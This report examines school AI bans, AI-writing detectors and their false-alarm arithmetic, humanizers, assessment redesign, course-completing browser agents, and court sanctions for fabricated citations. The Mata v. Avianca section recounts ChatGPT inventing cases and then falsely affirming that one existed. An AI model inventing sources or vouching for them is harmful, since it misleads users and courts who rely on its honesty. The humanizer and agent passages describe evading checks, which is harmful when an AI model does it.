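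Los Angeles looks more like a return to the first response. In 2022 the district blocked ChatGPT pending an assessment of risks and benefits. In 2026 it restricted AI while it reviewed instructional use and safeguards, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive (*LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*, 2026). The measure and the reason were almost the same as nearly four years earlier. The district also suspended a more developed rule, which had set a minimum age and required lessons before a student could use AI. Administrators may have had good reason to think that rule was failing, but they gave the board no evidence that it was.

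Critics also see New York's policy as a return to its earlier reaction to AI. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs Digital Promise, a nonprofit that works on technology in education, called it a "knee-jerk reaction", nearly the same words Banks had used about the first block. He expects children from richer families to learn AI at home while poorer children miss out. The policy also arrived with a new mayor and a new chancellor, so the reversal may reflect the change of leadership rather than lessons from experience.

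How much New York learns from the year depends on how it measures the results. The ban covers every student through eighth grade, so the city will have no comparable group of its own students still using AI. The trials involve only high school students, and schools apply to join them, so good results might reflect which schools volunteered. The school system says it is developing a "limited evaluation plan" for the trials, and a coalition of teachers, parents and students that welcomed the ban has complained that the city lacks metrics to evaluate tools. Even without a good comparison, the city could find out which products work with their AI turned off and whether teachers miss the AI features.

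Any further reversal will be harder than the last. Banks could change course in 2023 with an essay, but Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to any attempt to loosen the new rules. New York's advisory coalition is due to report in April 2027, almost four and a half years after ChatGPT's public release, and the Los Angeles committee has until the end of the school year to recommend a policy. Neither district has yet said how its teachers should handle an essay written with AI at home.

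## Software that tries to detect AI writing

A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote a take-home essay can run it through an AI-writing detector, software that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Detectors were among the fastest responses to ChatGPT. OpenAI released one in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. Turnitin, which has long sold plagiarism-detection software, had its own within six months of ChatGPT's launch, according to Local News Matters. The best detectors now make very few mistakes in controlled tests, but universities have been switching them off since 2023.

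### How a detector reaches a verdict

One method measures how predictable a text is. The detector gives the text to a language model and records how probable the model found each word, given the words before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Perplexity measures how unlikely the words in a text are. If every word had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, and if every word had a probability of 1/20, it would be 20. Chatbots choose likely words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity. People make odder choices and mix plain sentences with surprising ones, a variation that developers call burstiness. The commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

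The other method is to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort texts into groups. For its 2023 detector, OpenAI collected human texts, had several models write on the same topics, and trained a language model to tell the two apart. Pangram, a newer commercial detector, is also a classifier. Its developer says that repeated training on human texts that are easily mistaken for AI writing reduces its false alarms towards zero.

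Detection software gives each text a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the software reports AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the false-alarm rate as the probability that a human text scores at or above this threshold, and the miss rate as the probability that an AI text scores below it. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets more AI text through. Only a detector whose scores for human and AI texts never overlap avoids this trade-off.

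### How often a flag is wrong

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of human-written essays it flags. This is easy to confuse with the share of its flags that are wrong, which also depends on how many essays AI wrote. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 student essays, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 160 AI essays and 16 human ones, so 16 of its 176 flags, or one in eleven, are wrong. If the false-alarm rate were 10%, it would flag 80 human essays, and one flag in three would be wrong.

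In general, if AI wrote a share p of the essays, and the detector has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are wrong is:

f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp)

A small p makes flags as unreliable as a large f does. With the original detection rate of 80% and false positive rate of 2%, but only 20 AI essays among the 1,000, the detector would catch 16 of them and flag about 20 honest students, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. A teacher who sees a flag can't tell whether it came from a class with many AI essays or few.

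A detector's flags become more trustworthy as cheating becomes more common. But nobody knows how many essays AI writes. The available surveys mostly ask whether students use AI for school, which includes asking a chatbot to explain a topic.

### The first tools, and the markers they were meant to help

OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that, on a deliberately difficult set of texts, the company's detector caught 26% of AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. In the class of 1,000, that would mean catching 52 AI essays and accusing 72 honest students. OpenAI warned against using the tool as the main basis for a decision. It withdrew the detector on 20 July 2023, less than six months after releasing it, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

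That spring, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays. On average, they wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, and all seven flagged the same 18, according to Liang's later *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

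The likely cause was the detectors' reliance on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text's words are. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their words easier to predict. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, and when it simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more. The sample was small and the tools are now old, but any detector that relies on predictability could make the same error.

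Teachers working without software also did poorly. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted 63 unedited GPT-4 answers to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading, under the names of invented students. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, missed 94% of them and graded them on average half a grade boundary above the real students' work.

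### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Detectors have improved a great deal since then. Jabarian and Imas tested four of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages from four AI models. Pangram almost never misclassified human or AI passages. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged less than 3% of human passages in every genre, while an older free detector flagged between 31% and 78%.

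Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on text from newer models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly every passage that a model wrote from a simple prompt. When Epoch AI gave the models five samples of an author's work and told them to imitate the style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the resulting passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

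Detection software is a point in favour of early release, because developers need a model's writing to train a classifier to recognise it, and public release supplies plenty. The best detectors have also kept working on undisguised AI text through several generations of stronger models, whereas few school rules have stayed effective over the same period.

It is less clear whether the detectors are as accurate on student work, because neither test included student essays. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a blog post published by the British higher education think tank HEPI, mentions a study of 160 genuine student assignments with no false positives. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. By a common statistical rule of thumb, no errors in 160 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/160, or almost 2%, the rate that produced 16 false accusations above. Neither test included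 Turnitin's detector, which many universities bought. AcademicJobs reports that in a February 2026 study of 192 texts, Turnitin was right 61% of the time and did badly on texts that mixed human and AI writing.

AI text is even harder to detect when students run it through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it so that detectors classify it as human. Researchers disagree about how well this works. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught text rewritten by the humanizer StealthGPT. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model rewrite or replace 642 abstracts of published papers, then ran the output through another humanizer, Undetectable AI. Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of these abstracts.

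But *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used October 2026 data in which seven commercial detectors rated Undetectable AI's output, on average, only 13% likely to be human, and a rival humanizer's output 96%. The texts and settings differed from those of Karr and colleagues, and the detector or humanizer companies may have updated their software in between. A university that tests its detector in August cannot assume that the result still holds in October.

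Wang and colleagues also found that two open perplexity-based detectors did worse than chance on formal rewrites by 2026 models. More often than not, the detectors scored the human originals as more machine-like than the AI versions. All 11 commercial humanizers changed or dropped a number, name or quotation in at least 35% of the documents that contained one.

Light editing causes the opposite problem. When Karr and colleagues had a model polish human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, though it had flagged none of the untouched abstracts from the earlier period. A student who writes an essay and has AI smooth the English may be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write everything and then uses a good humanizer. The comparison makes the detector look a little worse than it should, because the researchers' prompt asked for a rewrite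 and not just corrected grammar, and some universities would forbid that. Palmer (2026) points out in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* that academics have not agreed where acceptable help ends and dishonesty begins. Even a perfect detector could only show that a model had shaped the wording, and a misconduct panel also has to know whether that broke a rule.

### Accusations, appeals and cancelled contracts

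Some universities rejected detectors almost immediately. The University of British Columbia declined to turn on Turnitin's in April 2023, and Vanderbilt University disabled it that August, according to Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), in which a Canadian working group recommends doing the same. The University of Waterloo stopped in September 2025, after the software rated human writing as 100% AI-generated in the university's own tests. In October 2026, *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) described a broader move away from detectors among US universities. Others kept paying for them, including California State University, which spent an extra $163,000 on Turnitin's detector in 2025, according to Local News Matters.

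Turnitin tells customers not to punish a student based on the score alone. Since July 2024 it has shown an asterisk in place of any score above zero and below 20%, because false positives are more common in that range.

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detection software in February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, a memo from the university's vice provost, Davis (2026) notes that Turnitin checked 148,547 pieces of work there in autumn 2024 and would have wrongly flagged almost 1,485 of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That assumes students wrote all of them unaided, but even if AI had written half, the figure would be over 700.

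According to the memo, a third of the university's hearing-board cases about AI between 2023 and 2025 also ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had offered only a detector's result. These findings do not mean that the students were innocent, but they show that instructors kept bringing cases their own university could not uphold, which distressed the students and took up everyone's time.

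In a case that reached a New York court, a professor at Adelphi University gave an autistic first-year student's essay a zero in November 2024 and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. The student denied it, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0%. Adelphi upheld the finding and ordered the student to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed the student, urging him to contest the finding.

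In January 2026 the judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear the student's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). The judge held that the professor's email had undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also denied the student an adviser, ignored the parents' results, and let the official who issued the finding handle the appeal. The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector was accurate, so a university with a fair procedure could still defend a case that included its score. The student took 14 months to overturn a penalty of a workshop and a mark on his record.

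### Detection as one signal among several

Washington State University cancelled its detector in the middle of a term, and some instructors objected. WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* records one complaint, that not every course can replace written assignments with work in class. Without the detector, instructors in those courses have to rely on their own judgement, which may be of little use, as the Reading markers showed.

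Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide how many false accusations it will tolerate, for example one in 200 human texts, and then set the detector's threshold to stay below that cap. Pangram was the only detector they tested that could meet so strict a cap and still catch nearly all the AI text. Karr and colleagues would allow a detector's score, if at all, only as one part of a review that also considers drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation. *A brief update*, Mills's account of returning to detection as a writing teacher, describes much the same routine, in which a student may have to discuss the essay before getting a grade.

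A teacher can calculate how much a second piece of evidence adds to a detector's flag. In the first example above, AI wrote 200 essays and people wrote 800, so the odds that AI wrote an essay are 1 to 4. The detector flags 80% of AI essays and 2% of human ones, so a flag is 40 times as likely for an AI essay and raises the odds to 10 to 1. Suppose the teacher then asks the student to explain the essay, and that 60% of students who used AI fail to do so, against 10% of honest students. A failure is six times as likely from a student who used AI, so it raises the odds to 60 to 1, while a good explanation lowers them to about 4 to 1.

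Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, which is the strongest argument against detectors in *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026). A teacher who sees a flag and then notices stock phrases in the essay has probably counted the same evidence twice, since the detector may have reacted to those phrases. Running the essay through more detectors has a similar flaw, since all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. The best detectors have proved accurate on texts whose origin researchers knew, so the paper goes too far when it likens agreement among detectors to agreement among phrenologists. An interview is not fully independent either, because a student who is still learning English may be more likely both to be flagged and to struggle in the meeting.

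Invented references do not raise this problem. Bassett and colleagues point out that submitting them is misconduct whether a person or an AI made them up, and a teacher can check them without a detector.

Teachers who treat a detector's score as weak evidence still need to know how reliable it is. In autumn 2025, Mills saw far more essays flagged than before and heard the same from other teachers. Mills suspected that Turnitin had changed its software to catch paraphrased text, but could not tell whether more students were cheating or the detector was making more mistakes.

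## Redesigned exams and teacher training

Schools and universities don't need to catch students using AI if they mark different kinds of work, such as essays written under supervision. This takes staff time and puts an extra burden on the students who find it hardest to reach an exam room.

### What teachers can set instead

Universities can bring back supervised handwritten exams quickly because they already have the rooms and the rules. But a two-hour exam cannot show whether a student can research a question for a month or improve a weak draft. Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), expects some staff to choose timed exams anyway because they are easy and familiar. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), it warns that this could narrow what universities assess and worsen existing inequities.

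In an oral exam, the examiner asks the student to explain an answer and then asks about the explanation, so a memorised script soon stops helping. Examining 300 students for ten minutes each takes 50 hours. Five minutes between students for notes and changeover raises the total to 75 hours, about two weeks of full-time work for one examiner. A second examiner, useful if a student appeals, would double the staff time to 150 hours.

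Marking 300 essays at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, so a teacher who replaces the essay with 75 hours of oral exams could save time. A teacher who keeps both needs that time on top of the marking. Spreading the exams over two weeks also lets the first students tell the last ones what to expect, so the teacher needs a large stock of questions.

Oral exams have to happen in person. The University of Sydney's *TL;DR*, a short guide for its teachers, lists online oral exams among the assessments at risk from AI. At a staff meeting, the university showed AI transcribing an online oral exam and helping the candidate (University of Sydney, 2025).

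Some teachers ask for notes, drafts and the document's version history, a log of how the text changed over time. The history can show whether an essay was pasted in all at once or added to over two weeks. Checking it for five minutes per student would take 25 hours for the same course. The history gives the teacher something concrete to discuss with the student, but it proves little by itself, because a student can retype a chatbot's essay slowly and make a few changes along the way.

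A teacher can also permit AI openly, for example by asking students to get a chatbot's answer to a question and correct it. Nobody has to police such a task, and students practise something they may do at work. But students can also have a chatbot make the corrections. TEQSA accepts that allowing any use of AI in an unsupervised task usually means allowing it for the whole task, so the mark may show little about the student.

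### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney's "two-lane" model separates secure assessments (lane 1), which students complete under supervision so that the university knows the work is theirs, from open ones (lane 2), where they may use AI. According to the university's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*, lane 1 assessments take place in person, and the examiner decides whether to allow AI. Lane 2 assessments are for learning, and teachers help students use AI where it is relevant.

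The model has no middle option in which students write an essay at home and may use AI only for brainstorming, because nobody can enforce that limit. *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment*, a post on the education blog needednowlt, contrasts such "discursive" rules with structural changes to the assessment itself.

Secure exams protect a qualification only if students have to pass them. Suppose a course gives 60% of its marks to open work and 40% to a supervised exam, with a pass mark of 50. A student who has AI do all the open work and scores 70% on it already has 42 marks, and needs only 20% in the exam to pass the course. For courses that rely on one secure task, TEQSA's guidance therefore makes that task a hurdle, meaning that students must pass it whatever their other marks. Slides from the University of Sydney describe a graduate certificate in education that uses oral exams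 as hurdles.

A university also has to decide how many secure exams a degree needs. TEQSA describes some institutions that put at least one in every subject, others that place a few at important points across the degree, and others that mix the two. For a degree with 24 subjects and 300 students, 75 hours of oral exams in each subject would total 1,800 hours, while six such exams across the degree would take 450.

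Securing a few exams across a degree is cheaper than securing every subject, but harder to introduce. Teaching teams have to plan together, and some academics will resist losing control of their own courses. TEQSA thinks this design suits professional degrees better than flexible ones, in which students choose their own combinations of subjects. Having fewer exams also means more depends on each one. Securing every subject is quicker because each teacher can act alone, but the degree then relies on dozens of teachers each running a secure exam properly. TEQSA suggests it as a possible interim measure.

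Australia's record is among the better evidence that early release gave institutions useful time. According to TEQSA (2025), its chief commissioner wrote to the sector three times in 2022 and 2023, and the agency published principles for reforming assessment in the same period. By July 2024, every Australian higher education provider had submitted an action plan. Teachers at the University of Sydney published the two-lane approach to assessment in 2023, and the university announced it as policy in November 2024 (statement reprinted in EDUtech Talks, *University of Sydney Leads the Way with AI-Integrated Assessments Policy*, 2024). The policy took effect in the second semester of 2025, about two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

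The University of New England, also in Australia, followed with its own two lanes, scheduled for the first trimester of 2026, according to UNE's *Assessment Architecture and TEQSA ‘Enacting Assessment Reform’*. The University of Auckland in New Zealand says Sydney's position informs its own. These universities took years, but the rule they arrived at does not depend on any weakness in a particular model. It is less certain that teachers apply it well. TEQSA found in September 2025 that many institutions were still struggling to reform, and urged them to check that supposedly secure exams were not "routinely compromised".

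### Software that takes the whole course

A chatbot writes text that a student has to copy into the right place. A browser agent, which is a language model connected to a web browser, also enters the text itself. The software sends the model the contents of a page, the model chooses an action such as clicking a button or typing an answer, and the browser carries it out. This repeats with each new page. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills describes a student telling the browser to log in to Canvas, a widely used course website, and complete everything due that day.

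By autumn 2025, students could have an AI browser complete online assignments for them. In September the AI company Perplexity made its Comet browser free for students. Weeks later a developer posted a 16-second clip of Comet finishing what appeared to be a 45-minute web design assignment on the online course platform Coursera. Fortune (2025) reported that Perplexity's chief executive replied, "Absolutely don't do this."

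By November, teachers at California's community colleges were reporting agents that completed quizzes, discussions and assignments in Canvas. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) explains that colleges have trouble noticing these agents because they appear to the website as ordinary browsers such as Chrome. Scapin's *Agentic AI Can Complete Whole Courses for Students. Now What?* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a developer, Advait Paliwal, offered an agent called Einstein that could complete entire online courses. Durham University put the price of one such service at $2,400 a year, before extra charges. By August, some American students were leaving whole online courses to agents while they scrolled on their phones or played games, according to a New York Times report summarised in Sina's *智能体成“逃课神器* (2026).

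AI agents undo many of the changes that teachers made with chatbots in mind. A teacher might have replaced a long essay with weekly quizzes, discussion posts and questions about the course's own readings, expecting students to find it tedious to paste all of that into a chatbot. With an agent, students no longer need to paste anything, because once it has logged in it can open the readings itself. Version histories also become weaker evidence that a student wrote an essay, because software that controls a browser can type one in stages.

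Sydney's secure lane had been in force for only weeks when Comet became free to students, but it still works because an agent in a browser cannot sit an exam in a supervised room. The open lane is more vulnerable because it depends on students learning by working alongside AI, and an agent can do the task without the student reading the question. A university can still certify what its students know at the end of a degree, but it has less assurance that they practised along the way.

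### How far the change has spread

Student surveys give a rough idea of how many British universities have changed their assessments. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025 for the think tank HEPI. Of these, 65% agreed that their university had changed assessment a lot in response to AI, up from 56% a year earlier, and 11% disagreed.

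The figure does not show how many of the new assessments are secure. Some universities that had moved to 24-hour take-home papers during the Covid pandemic went back to traditional exams. Others now set work that requires students to use AI. Some students complained that exams had simply become harder.

A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) committee reported in August 2026 that AI could produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum. According to Higher Ed Dive, the committee asked that departments be allowed to change their courses without year-long reviews by several committees. In doing so, it acknowledged that MIT's procedures were too slow, even though MIT has more AI expertise than most institutions. The committee also recommended that every class post a clear AI policy, according to MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors*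 (2026).

Professional bodies have made some of the clearest changes. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has almost 260,000 members, introduced remote exams during the pandemic. City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* reports that ACCA decided to end them from March 2026, with few exceptions, because AI had made them too difficult to police. That date is three years and three months after ChatGPT's release. ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods had outpaced its safeguards, according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026).

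The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, is weaker evidence, though the case looks similar. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) has required most candidates to sit it at a test centre since August 2026. LSAC's *Upcoming Changes to the LSAT Process* gives the test's long-term security and integrity as the reason, and ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to organised cheating. LSAC might well have made the same decision even if nobody had released a chatbot.

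### Students moved faster than their teachers

Redesigned assessments need staff who understand what AI can do. The table compares how quickly British students took up AI with how quickly American schools trained their teachers. The student figures come from HEPI's annual surveys, including Freeman (2025), *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, and are dated by year of publication. The teacher figures come from the EdWeek Research Center's surveys, reported in Education Week (2025) and Heubeck (2026), *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* The district figures come from RAND, as reported in Banerji (2025), *More Teachers Than Ever Before Are Trained on AI*.

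| Year | UK undergraduates using generative AI for assessed work | US teachers with any AI training | US districts that had trained teachers on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 13% | 23% |
| 2024 | 53% | 42% | 48% |
| 2025 | 88% | 50% | – |
| 2026 | 94% | 58% | – |

The surveys cover different countries and kinds of institution, so the size of the gap between student AI use and teacher training in any one year means little, but the pace of change is more informative. AI use among British students rose from about half to nearly nine in ten within a year, while American schools took more than three years after ChatGPT's release to give 58% of teachers at least one training session. In HEPI's 2026 survey, 48% of students thought their teaching staff were helping them develop AI skills for their careers, though 68% considered such skills essential. Students mostly use AI for fairly modest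 tasks, such as explaining a concept, but the share who put AI-written text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026.

"Any training" is also a broad measure. Heubeck reports that only 9% of teachers had ongoing training by winter 2026. *AI Early Adopters* (Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues, 2026) cites national survey data in which only 2% described their training as substantial.

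Teacher training on AI rarely covered assessment. RAND interviewed leaders in 14 districts, and 13 of them had made the training voluntary. Most districts wrote their own materials, and half had struggled to find experts who knew how to use AI in education. They focused on easing teachers' fears and letting them try the tools. A teacher can leave such a session able to plan lessons with a chatbot but without knowing how to run 30 oral exams in a week.

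Poorer districts were further behind. In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, against 39% of high-poverty ones. If districts kept to their plans, nearly all of the low-poverty group and six in ten of the high-poverty group would have done so by autumn 2025. But such plans are a poor guide. In autumn 2023, 60% of districts had trained teachers or planned to by the end of that school year, yet only 48% said in autumn 2024 that they had, according to eSchool News' *More districts eye AI training for teachers* (2025). RAND drew a new sample each time, so part of the difference may be chance.

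### Who pays for a secure exam

Remote exams and take-home work let some people study who otherwise could not, and secure exams remove some of that access. In August 2025, about 10,400 of the LSAT's 26,559 candidates (39%) took it remotely. LSAC planned more than 32,000 test-centre seats for August 2026 to make room for them. It kept the remote test for people who live far from a centre and for some with medical or disability-related needs, according to The National Jurist's *LSAT to require in-person testing for most applicants beginning in August 2026*.

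ACCA makes exceptions for medical needs and for places with no exam centre, but students elsewhere may still live far from one. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, students said there was only one centre in Northern Ireland and none in Devon or Cornwall. One student faced a 280-mile round trip. Some of them still thought there had been a lot of cheating in the remote exams.

Every exception weakens exam security, because a candidate at home can use the same AI tools that led the organisation to abandon remote exams. Monitoring software is one answer, but it brings legal duties in Europe, where the European Union's AI Act classes software that monitors students during tests as high-risk (Constantin, 2026, *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*). Universities could instead pay for supervised seats in colleges or libraries near their students. For degrees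 taught entirely online, that may be the most realistic way to keep the qualification credible. TEQSA has advised institutions to look carefully at any degree that depends on fully online assessment.

For disabled students, the format of an exam matters as much as the place. A timed handwritten exam penalises someone with a hand tremor or dyslexia, and an oral exam can penalise someone who stammers. Laptops without internet access, extra time and a choice of format solve many of these problems with modest extra resources. In the course of 300 students, giving 30 of them double time in the oral exam would add five hours to the original 50. The greater burden may fall on the students, who have to document a condition and ask for arrangements they did not need for a take-home essay.

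Part-time students lose wages or pay for childcare when they attend an exam on a fixed weekday. A degree with six secure exams would require fewer such days than one with 24. But TEQSA cautions that tightly integrated assessment makes it harder to change subjects or move between degrees, and part-time students, who may take many years to finish and pause along the way, are more likely to need to do both.

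## Court penalties for fabricated citations

Courts had an advantage over universities because, long before ChatGPT, American lawyers already had a duty to check the law they cited. Less than seven months after the chatbot's release, a federal judge in New York punished two lawyers for neglecting that duty. Judges have since fined, suspended and removed lawyers over invented citations, but the number of cases has kept rising.

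### How an invented case reaches a judge

Lawyers usually support a point of law by citing earlier decisions. A citation such as "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" gives the volume, the series of law reports, the page, the court and the year. A language model can hallucinate all of these parts, and the wording of a request can make that more likely. A lawyer who asks for cases that support an argument will most likely get a list of cases, even if no court has ever accepted the argument.

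In Mata v. Avianca, Roberto Mata said a metal serving cart had injured his knee on an Avianca flight, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he tried ChatGPT, which he believed was a "super search engine". According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had stopped the time limit from running, and it gave an argument that cited no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and the chatbot made them up.

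Schwartz looked up one of the cases, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, could not find it, and cited it to the court anyway. He was not admitted to practise there, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document, which they filed on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Castel searched too, then ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Castel called the legal analysis in Varghese "gibberish", and the page number cited for it fell inside a different case. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, it replied that the case existed and was on the main legal databases. This reply could not confirm the case, because the model produced it in the same way as the original citation.

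### The duty to check

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most documents filed in civil cases in federal trial courts. Anyone who presents one, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that, as far as they know after an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. An argument that turns out to be wrong breaks the rule only if the filer did not check it reasonably, in which case a judge may impose whatever penalty is enough to deter the filer and others like them. A law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

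Judges can also rely on their inherent power, the authority any court has to control its own proceedings without a written rule. This power covers more kinds of misconduct than Rule 11, but to use it, a judge must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith or in a way that amounts to bad faith.

Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. Schwartz had reason to suspect that cited cases did not exist but avoided confirming it, both lawyers misled the court, and LoDuca falsely claimed to be on vacation to gain more time. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had confessed early.

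Castel's order briefly spread the problem because he attached the fake Varghese opinion as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two major legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, took in its text and added links that led to other fake cases. The publishers adapted far faster than the lawyers did, replacing the text within days with an image that nobody could search or link to. By June 2026 only one other court had cited Varghese, in an order disciplining a lawyer.

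### Heavier penalties

At least one state imposed severe discipline early. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, a legal-data company's summary of 19 American matters, reports that a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer for a year and a day in November 2023, with 90 days to be served at once. The lawyer had learned before a hearing that the cases ChatGPT supplied were wrong, said nothing, and then blamed an intern. Most judges imposed much lighter penalties. In April 2025, a New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000.

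In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, decided fines for fabricated citations were not working. The case, Johnson v. Dunn, was a prisoner's suit against the former head of the state's prison system, whom the law firm Butler Snow was defending. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), a partner had asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and put them into two motions without checking them. A more junior lawyer, who did not usually check citations his supervisors had added, signed and filed both.

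The written rules did not quite cover this conduct. The motions concerned discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Rule 11 does not apply to discovery motions, and the rules that do apply do not address false statements of law. Alabama's professional conduct rules forbid only knowing falsehoods. Judge Manasco instead used the court's inherent power to publicly reprimand three lawyers, remove them from the case and refer them to the bar, which licenses lawyers. She did not fine them, because reprimands and modest fines had proved "insufficient deterrents". The firm had argued that genuine cases supported the same points, but she called that "pure luck".

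In England, the High Court had reached a similar view a month earlier in Ayinde v Haringey, where a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In a second matter heard alongside it, 18 of the 45 authorities cited were fictitious, and a solicitor had relied on research that his own client had done with AI. The judges referred lawyers in both matters to their regulators. They considered contempt proceedings against the barrister, which can end in prison, but chose not to start them. They warned that guidance alone was not enough.

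Fines grew in 2026. In March the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, and made them pay their opponents' legal fees. The court wrote that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate". The lawyers probably used AI, but they refused to say whether they had, and the court did not decide the point.

The largest American total in Vaquill's list is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky. The judge imposed $15,500 in fines, at $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of eight real authorities with invented quotations. The remaining $94,704.38 was for the other side's legal fees. When challenged, the lawyers had deleted the fake citations but kept the statements of law they were meant to support, which the judge called a "coverup". The court also permanently dismissed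 the client's claims.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the most widely cited record of these decisions. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, usually citations, and a few in which the use of AI remained an allegation. Its totals cover every country.

| Date | Decisions in the database |
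|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | 116 |
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

About 90% of the first 712 decisions dated from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which leaves roughly 70 for the previous two years. When Vaquill downloaded the data in October 2026, it covered 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves had filed the material in 885 of the American decisions, lawyers in 587, and others, such as expert witnesses and judges, in the rest. Vaquill counted 4 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October.

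These are counts of what courts noticed and wrote about. The number of recorded cases, C, is the product of three quantities:

C = N × e × d

The number of recorded cases depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, what share of those filings still contain a fabrication when they reach the court, and what share of those fabrications someone catches and a court mentions in a decision. Nobody knows any of these three figures. American cases involving lawyers rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. If AI-assisted filings had grown tenfold and the share of fabrications caught and mentioned had tripled, the share of filings with a fabrication would have fallen by about half, and lawyers would have become more careful even as cases rose. If AI-assisted filings had grown only threefold and the share caught and mentioned had not changed, the share with a fabrication would have risen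 about fivefold.

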